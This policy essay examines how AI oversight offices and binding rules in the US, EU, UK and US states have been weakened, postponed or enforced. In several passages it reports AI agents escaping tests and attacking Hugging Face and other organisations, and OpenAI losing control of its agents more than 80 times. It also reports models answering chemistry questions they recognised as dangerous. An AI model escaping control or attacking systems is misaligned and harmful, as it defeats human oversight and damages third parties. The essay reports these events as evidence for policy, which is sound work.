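The record so far gives the optimists little support. If Reuters has the dates right, Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to run the centre in about April. In the following six months the centre stopped publishing its reports, lost a director and had little influence on the largest federal decision yet about a frontier model. One of its two White House managers was among those who stopped the reports. Closeness may still help the centre under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of coordinating AI policy in October. A large budget request or the return of public reports would be good evidence that it had helped.

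None of this proves that the administration set out to weaken the centre. Officials signed three new testing agreements within weeks of removing Burns, then took the details off the website, which looks more like conflict between rival officials than a plan. Freeman and Jacobs also exclude ordinary policy changes from their definition, and a new government is entitled to decide that an office should deal with national security rather than Biden-era ideas of safety. But an office can lose its independence through disorder as well as hostility.

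### What the centre still does

The centre still tests frontier models and publishes guidance on how to test them. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft advice on giving language models standardised tests. On November 24, more than five months after the halt, it asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. The comment period runs until late February 2027.

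It also helps private companies build tests. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry. Scale tested about thirty frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway.

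The public therefore still gets methods from the centre, and got some results through Scale. The partnership with Scale began in February 2025 and outlasted two name changes and several changes of leadership. Few people oppose technical work of this kind, but it is less useful to a legislator than a report on what a particular company's model can do.

### The federal reporting duties that disappeared

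The centre outlived Biden's executive order, but the reporting duties in the same order did not. The order, signed on October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report:

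- their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned the model's weights and how the company kept them secure
- the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do something dangerous

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The order took its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports from AI developers. The department ran a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly.

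Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The department had not finished its rule, so the new administration had nothing to repeal. It could stop work on the rule without holding a public comment period or issuing a final decision that it would have to defend in court. If the department had issued the rule in late 2024, the new Congress could probably still have overturned it through its fast-track procedure, but only with a vote in both chambers.

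The centre and the reporting duties fared differently because the centre had employees, a place within NIST, agreements with companies and supporters in both parties, while the duties rested on one president's decision to use an old statute. That statute, the Defense Production Act, did not disappear with the order, and a later president could use it again. But the government can't easily recover the information it failed to collect in the meantime. For instance, it has no continuous record of how the largest companies protected their models' weights in 2025, and it can no longer compare the companies' early reports with what happened later.

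In this case, the legal power to demand information ended in a day, while the office that could only ask for it continued. That also complicates any claim that offices are the fragile part of government capacity. A duty set by statute would have been much safer than one set by order, and so would an office created by statute.

### Statutes did not save other offices

Three older bodies had the statutory footing that the US centre lacks, and governments weakened or closed all of them.

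Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice independent of the executive branch. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it, and over about two decades it produced some 750 reports on subjects from nuclear waste to computer security. By the mid-1990s it cost about $22 million a year. Republicans won both houses in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they wanted an example of such a cut. Some also thought the office's reports came too slowly to help with legislation, or resented its scepticism about Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress gave it no further operating money, and it closed in September 1995.

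Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has had no staff for more than thirty years. Supporters have tried several times since to restore its funding. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the money did not get through the rest of the process. The office's history is the clearest warning that authorizing an office does not keep it running. It does not show that a president can easily kill an office that Congress supports, because Congress itself defunded this one, which was its own adviser.

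The Office of Financial Research had better protection against budget cuts. Congress created it within the Treasury in 2010, after the financial crisis, to collect data and warn about risks to the financial system. Large financial companies fund it through fees, so it does not depend on yearly appropriations. It can subpoena data, and its director serves a six-year term. Its first director, Richard Berner, nevertheless left at the end of 2017, before his term ended, and an acting director took over. During 2018 the administration cut the office's budget by about a quarter and told around 40 employees they would lose their jobs.

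Independent funding had protected the office from budget cuts by Congress, but the Treasury still had great influence over how much the office spent. The vacancy strengthened that influence, since an acting director who owed the job to the Treasury had little reason to resist. But the office kept its legal powers and used them under the next administration, issuing a rule in 2024 that required financial firms to supply daily data on a part of the short-term lending market that regulators had been unable to monitor well. By contrast, a new president could not have revived the Office of Technology Assessment without persuading Congress to pay for it.

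AIP's *FYI* (2026) reports that Trump fired all 24 members of the National Science Board in April 2026. The board sets policy for the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. A statute has required the board to exist since the 1950s, and its part-time members serve six-year terms. The foundation had already lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had gone a year without a confirmed director. The White House had twice proposed cutting the foundation's budget by about half.

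These cases don't show that a statute makes no difference. They are well known because something went wrong, while statutory offices that kept working get little attention. The Office of Financial Research plausibly survived because only Congress could abolish it.

### How often do agencies disappear?

Political scientists used to think that government agencies almost never died. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that of 175 organisations that existed within federal departments in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. That 85% survival rate would make almost any new office seem a safe use of advocates' effort.

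David Lewis challenged this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which followed more than 400 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by 1997. Changes in political control were a main cause, with agencies in more danger when their opponents came to power. Much of the difference between the two findings comes from the samples. Kaufman began with organisations that existed in 1923, many of which had already survived their dangerous early years. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation and included boards and offices that presidents and department heads had set up without a statute. The US centre resembles Lewis's agencies much more than Kaufman's.

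Later studies support Lewis's view that politics matters. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rises during its first years and then falls. In another 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies more insulated from presidential control last longer. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell traced spending on every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was more likely to shrink or end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. Their study is especially relevant to hollowing out because it measured programmes' size as well as their survival.

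A rough calculation from Lewis's figure gives a higher survival rate than the 50% in the worked comparison. If governments had created the agencies at an even pace between 1946 and 1997, the agencies would have had an average of about 25 years in which to end. A constant risk of a little under 4% a year would eliminate 62% of them in that time. At that rate, a new office would have about an 86% chance of lasting four years. That may be too optimistic, because the risk is not really constant and is probably higher for an office without a statute. But even if the yearly risk were twice as high, the chance would be about 73%.

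Abolition alone therefore can't justify a figure as low as 50% over one presidential term. Most of the danger has to come from weakening, which studies of termination were not designed to detect. They would probably count the US centre as a survivor, since it has kept its place in NIST and much of its work under three names. They would probably also count an office that had lost its director, its budget increase and its right to publish, as long as it still existed.

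## Are binding rules harder to undo?

Repealing a law requires a public vote. But legislators can also postpone a rule or rewrite it before it takes effect, the federal government can try to override a state's rule, and officials can leave a rule unenforced. AI laws passed since 2024 provide examples of each. Most of these examples involve everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, because there are still very few binding safety rules for frontier models.

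### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU AI Act places some of its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now start in August 2028.

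The change went through the EU's ordinary legislative process, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal. Tech Jacks Solutions, an AI compliance site, had described the talks as deadlocked for months before negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started on time, so a deadlock would have helped their supporters. They lost despite this advantage, which supporters of an office that is funded yearly don't have.

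The Commission had a practical reason for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and some member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the duties. When a government sets a duty before the standards and enforcement authorities are in place, opponents have a reasonable argument for postponing it.

The Omnibus was only a partial retreat. It postponed the duties that needed the most supporting work and added prohibitions, which need less. Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the duties on general-purpose AI models, which matter most to AI safety advocates, kept their original dates. The EU AI Office's power to enforce them also began in August 2026 as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus banned further kinds of AI system and gave the office a larger enforcement role.

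Even so, the delay leaves people with less protection in the meantime. If a biased hiring system rejects someone in early 2027, the postponed duties will not yet apply to its provider.

### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that year, they agreed only to delay the law until June 30, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

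Enterprise DNA reports that Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court as unconstitutional, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold on April 27. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 Act will never take effect.

The replacement drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, but keeps transparency, disclosure and record-keeping duties. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. In effect, Colorado turned a substantive rule into a disclosure duty. The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's suit could delay it. LawFuel noted that enforcement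 also depends on the attorney general first writing detailed rules.

The Act might well have lost its duty of care even without the lawsuit, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit mattered. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to growing worries about overregulation, which also prompted the federal campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay. Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the Act, and the replacement had broad bipartisan support.

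The long wait made the Act much easier to defeat. For almost two years, no company had to obey it, and defeating it would not have taken away a protection that any Colorado resident already had. California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Advocates who win a binding rule have good reason to ask for an early start date if companies and officials can be ready by then.

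### Federal pressure on state laws

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Displacing it takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation authorized by one, or a court ruling that the law is invalid. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that tried to use all three. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He also asked the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws.

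The results over the following year were mixed. Congress passed no general preemption of state AI laws, although the draft Great American AI Act included a three-year version. Colorado repealed its 2024 Act while the Justice Department was helping xAI fight it. In July 2026, the administration published a further proposal against state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

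Minnesota kept its ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated the right to free speech. The Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

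A federal judge refused to block the ban, first on July 31 and again on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ban stayed in force, but the judge had not settled whether it was constitutional, and a company that sued sooner might have done better.

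State laws on frontier models had also survived as of October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared enacted laws in California, New York and Illinois. Salib argued in 2025 that Congress did not need to block state AI laws in advance, because it could override them later if they became a tangle. That is a good reason to let states experiment, but it also means advocates who win a state rule may have to defend it in Washington for years.

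### What SB 53 requires, and who enforces it

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it is a better test of whether officials use a rule once they have it. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers' published safety frameworks must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models and govern their own use of those models. They must update a framework within 30 days of any material change, National Law Review reports.

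The framework then becomes binding, because a large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law. Penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

Legislators had weakened these provisions before passing the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, they answered opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation. Without the audit requirement, California had no auditor to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

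The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes four kinds:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
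- outside testing, a model deceptively gets around its developer's controls in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, fell outside this list, even though OpenAI's agents kept it up for about two and a half days. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had been reported hurt, and the agents had come from a test. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It had opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

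That was a gap in the law, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has also accused OpenAI of breaking the law's existing requirements at least three times in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a framework that promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

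OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra at that policy's highest level of cyber risk, so it had not hidden the danger of cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. The missing tiers matter more under SB 53 than they might under a law that set its own safety standards, because SB 53 mainly requires a company to keep its own published promises.

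### California sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act against OpenAI, though mainly over the Hugging Face attack. By the end of September, his office had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16.

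California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and not specific to AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards, and he seeks a court order and civil penalties. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

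The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A subpoena is much stronger than the US centre's voluntary agreements, but a company with good lawyers can still slow an investigation.

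An elected attorney general could therefore pursue a frontier developer without waiting for a specialised AI office or the federal government. This is a strength of enforcing rules through the general legal system, though some of the credit belongs to laws that AI safety advocates did not have to campaign for. Bonta's office also needs its own expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes the office's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would add only a little government capacity, but a technical case would be hard to bring without them.

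The law's weakness has since become an argument for strengthening it. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

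These are only recommendations, and the legislature would have to enact most of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats SB 53 as a first step that would generate evidence for later policies. But the evidence that persuaded Newsom came largely from incidents the law did not cover.

### What makes a rule last?

Federal agencies have to give reasons when they repeal a rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The agency issued a new version of the requirement in 1984, but manufacturers had built cars without airbags in the meantime.

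Legislatures are freer to reverse their decisions. No one could have challenged Colorado's repeal in court on the ground that legislators had not justified it. A statute is protected mainly by the difficulty of passing another one, which varies widely between legislatures. Congress struggles to pass laws, while Colorado's legislature changed the same AI law two years in a row.

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan modelled how long major federal laws passed since the 1950s lasted before a later Congress significantly amended them. They found that the political conditions when a law passed affected how long it went unamended. For instance, laws passed when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress were more likely to be amended, probably because they contain compromises that one side or the other wants to undo.

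That finding would have favoured Colorado's Act, since Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship in 2024. One law can't refute a statistical pattern, but the governor's reservations show that a single party can be divided too. The study also counts amendments as instability, although an amendment can strengthen a law. If California adopts Newsom's recommendations, SB 53 will count as unstable even though its supporters will benefit from the change.

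Companies' spending on compliance may also protect rules from repeal. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik compared what happened to major American reforms after they passed and argued that reforms last when businesses reorganise around them. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, airlines built new route networks, and few people had an interest in going back to regulation. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but gave nobody much reason to oppose new ones, so Congress soon began adding them.

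A frontier developer that has already hired people to write safety reports may similarly prefer a law that makes its rivals do the same. Such support probably protects a law best when most of the cost of compliance comes at the start, because a company that pays heavily every year still has a reason to lobby for relief. It does little to protect a law that has not yet taken effect. Many employers had been preparing for Colorado's original Act, and Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised them to redirect their plans towards its replacement.

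Rules also last longer when several parties can enforce them. SB 53 is weak on this point because only the attorney general can seek penalties. Employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers, but they can win only court orders and legal fees, and they cannot make the company follow its safety framework. If a future attorney general loses interest, the duty will remain law, but companies will have much less reason to take it seriously.

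### How offices and rules fail

| Case | What happened | How fast | How visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's public reports | White House officials paused them, and they had not resumed five months later | At once | No vote or published decision |
| Federal reporting duties under Biden's order | A new president revoked the order | One day | Public, but with no hearing or vote |
| EU high-risk duties | Legislators postponed them by a year or more | About eight months from proposal to law | Public negotiations and votes |
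| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Legislators delayed it, then replaced it | About two years from signature | Public debate and votes |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | A judge refused to block it, and xAI appealed | Not undone so far | Public court rulings |
| SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | A watchdog alleged repeated breaches | Within months of the law taking effect | Only to people who compared technical documents |

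Statutory rules took longer to undo than powers that depended on the president or White House officials. The extra months gave supporters time to organise, but those in the EU and Colorado still failed to save the original rules.

Postponing or repealing a rule is also easier to notice than the weakening of a government office. A journalist can report that legislators have delayed a rule by sixteen months, and a voter can find out who supported the change. When an office loses a good director or stops publishing, outsiders may need months to discover what the public has lost.

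Non-enforcement is the exception, because officials can stop enforcing a rule as quickly and quietly as they can weaken an office. Courts rarely make federal agencies enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. An unenforced rule is still easier to revive than an office whose staff have left, because a new official can start using it without first rebuilding a team, although a technical investigation will still need specialists.

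The worked comparison gave an early rule a 70% chance of lasting but assumed that somebody would then enforce it. If the chance of serious enforcement is only 50%, the rules-first strategy falls from 3.5 points to 1.75, and the capacity-first strategy falls from 3.6 to 1.8 because its later rule needs enforcing too. But if a surviving office raises the chance of enforcement to 75%, capacity first is worth 2.7 points. Rules first would be worth slightly more, at 2.8 points, if its campaign also won investigators for the attorney general and they raised the chance of enforcing the early rule to 80%.

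## What followed where the office came first, and where the rules did?

The United Kingdom set up an AI testing institute in November 2023 and still has no law on frontier AI. The European Union wrote its law first and then had to find people to enforce it. For about three years they have roughly followed the two strategies in the worked comparison, though neither was running an experiment.

### Britain builds an institute

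Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the institute in an October 2023 speech. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test models itself, so that it did not have to rely on companies' tests of their own models. Winter and Bullock made much the same case in 2026.

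The institute was well funded from the start. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) reports that it began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. Its recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute could pay more than usual civil service rates, and for many technical jobs it could hire people of almost any nationality. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a startup within government. ABC News reports that the US centre's budget is an eighth of the institute's, which would put the institute's current spending at about $80 million a year.

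Much of what the institute publishes is technical. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Late that year, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although some newer models took them much longer.

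This has gone well as an attempt to build capacity. The institute was publishing test results about seven months after it opened. It has also survived a change of governing party and the removal of "safety" from its name, without the vacancies and silences that weakened the US centre.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour promised in its manifesto for the July 2024 election to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won, and in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would seek to establish such legislation but named no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law the following year would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

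No such bill appeared in 2025. In June, the Guardian reported that ministers had originally planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over their models to the institute for testing. They had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Neither reason had much to do with what the institute had learned about AI.

By late 2026 the promise was still unfulfilled. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November 18 report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power for the government to demand access to models or halt a dangerous release, and of any general duty on developers to report incidents. The committee has a Labour chair and a Labour majority, so the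 criticism came partly from the government's own party.

Ministers had begun to act the month before, after AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. One aim of the changes was to find out about serious AI incidents and near misses. Later that month, Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reported that the government had proposed a new clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

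The clause would be a big change for an institute that has always had to ask for access. But a power to inspect is still some way short of what Labour promised, because it would help the government learn about frontier models without setting a standard for how safe they must be. Ministers also seem unsure how much further to go. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should reach and which risks they should address.

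### What companies can refuse

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued in 2024 that the government's testing institute depended too much on companies' consent. Developers could decide which models to share, when to share them and how much to reveal. The testers could not delay a release, even if they found something alarming. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted testing to be part of a legal regime in which public bodies could demand access and act on the results.

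Some evidence already supported this worry. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to access before release, although several companies had endorsed pre-release testing at Sunak's summit five months earlier. Access improved later that year, but only because the companies agreed to it.

The MPs make the same argument in 2026. They praise the institute's work, then point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers in October not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but Narayan had no law to enforce this.

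Voluntary testing also has advantages. A company that invites testers in has a reason to explain its systems and fix what they find, while a company under investigation may let its lawyers decide what to hand over, as California's attorney general found with OpenAI. Legal powers need not end voluntary cooperation, but they could make developers more guarded. Under the present voluntary arrangement, however, the institute needs to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

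A British statute would have limited reach. The MPs note that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could restrict what those companies sell to British customers, but it might struggle to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco that refused entry.

### Europe writes the law, then hires

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added most of the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act came into force in August 2024. The Commission created the EU AI Office in January 2024, as the OECD records, before the law was finished. But negotiators had agreed on the law's main terms in December 2023, and the office's purpose from the start was to apply them.

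The office had well over 100 responsibilities by Transformer's count, and more than 125 staff in autumn 2025. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes. Those are good salaries in most European professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million. Hiring took months, and some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office was under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities.

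Two of the most important jobs, head of the AI safety unit and lead scientific adviser, were still empty, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December. At least two staff members had left for the British institute that year. The European office had a legal mandate that the British institute lacked, but Britain could offer better pay and a simpler hiring process.

The office planned to hire another 35 people by the end of 2025, bringing it to about 160. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports a count of just over 140 from 2026, after Anthropic had revealed its Mythos model. If the figures are comparable, the office had grown by less than half as much as planned. A little over 40 of its staff worked in the safety unit.

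McNeil (2026) reported on July 31, in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, that the office was expanding by 38 people as enforcement began. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a slower timetable, with about 40 more posts becoming available during 2027 in the two units that enforce the Act. That would raise the units' combined staff from 71 to about 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200.

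### A code before the penalties

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad. For instance, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which leaves them to guess how much is enough. The EU AI Office therefore had independent experts draft a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can sign and follow the code to show that it is meeting its legal duties, or meet them another way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

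By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information, and more detailed ones. This lets a small office concentrate its effort and gives companies a reason to sign.

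The code seems to have influenced companies before anyone could fine them. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess four kinds of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 covers nearly the same four. A watchdog later accused OpenAI of breaching that framework in California, which suggests that it is harder to get a company to act on a category of danger than to write it down.

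An early binding rule thus served some of the functions that Winter and Bullock expect of an office. It brought experts together to turn a vague duty into a detailed one, and they could revise the code without amending the Act. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the EU AI Office could not enforce them for the first year.

### Enforcement since August 2026

That changed on August 2, 2026. Christoph sets out the office's powers in order of severity:

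1. It can require a company to hand over documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can require the company to reduce a risk, or in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The British institute has none of these powers.

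Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office very cooperative before then. Companies with the most capable models had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and has now appointed a lead scientific adviser.

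The EU, meanwhile, faced a much harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language article, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. The law already required companies to report serious incidents, so either OpenAI reported the attack late or the requirement didn't cover it.

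On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could even recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The office followed up in October with requests for information about the attacks, sent to both companies because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

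*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers the attacks. It exempts research and, in general, testing before a model's release, and both companies were testing when their agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubted this in October. If they are right, the EU will be unable to punish the most alarming incidents of 2026 despite having both a law and an office. California's SB 53 had already missed the Hugging Face attack.

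A fine could take a long time even if the Commission has a good case. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but took two years, until December 2025, to fine the company. The team handling platforms also had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. At the same pace, an investigation that began this month would produce a fine in late 2028.

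### What did each order produce?

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Office created | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Initial funding | £100 million | €46.5 million |
| Specialists | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | Just over 40 people in the safety unit (2026) |
| Binding duties on frontier developers | None by November 2026 | Since August 2025 |
| Power to demand access to models | Proposed in October 2026 | Since August 2026 |

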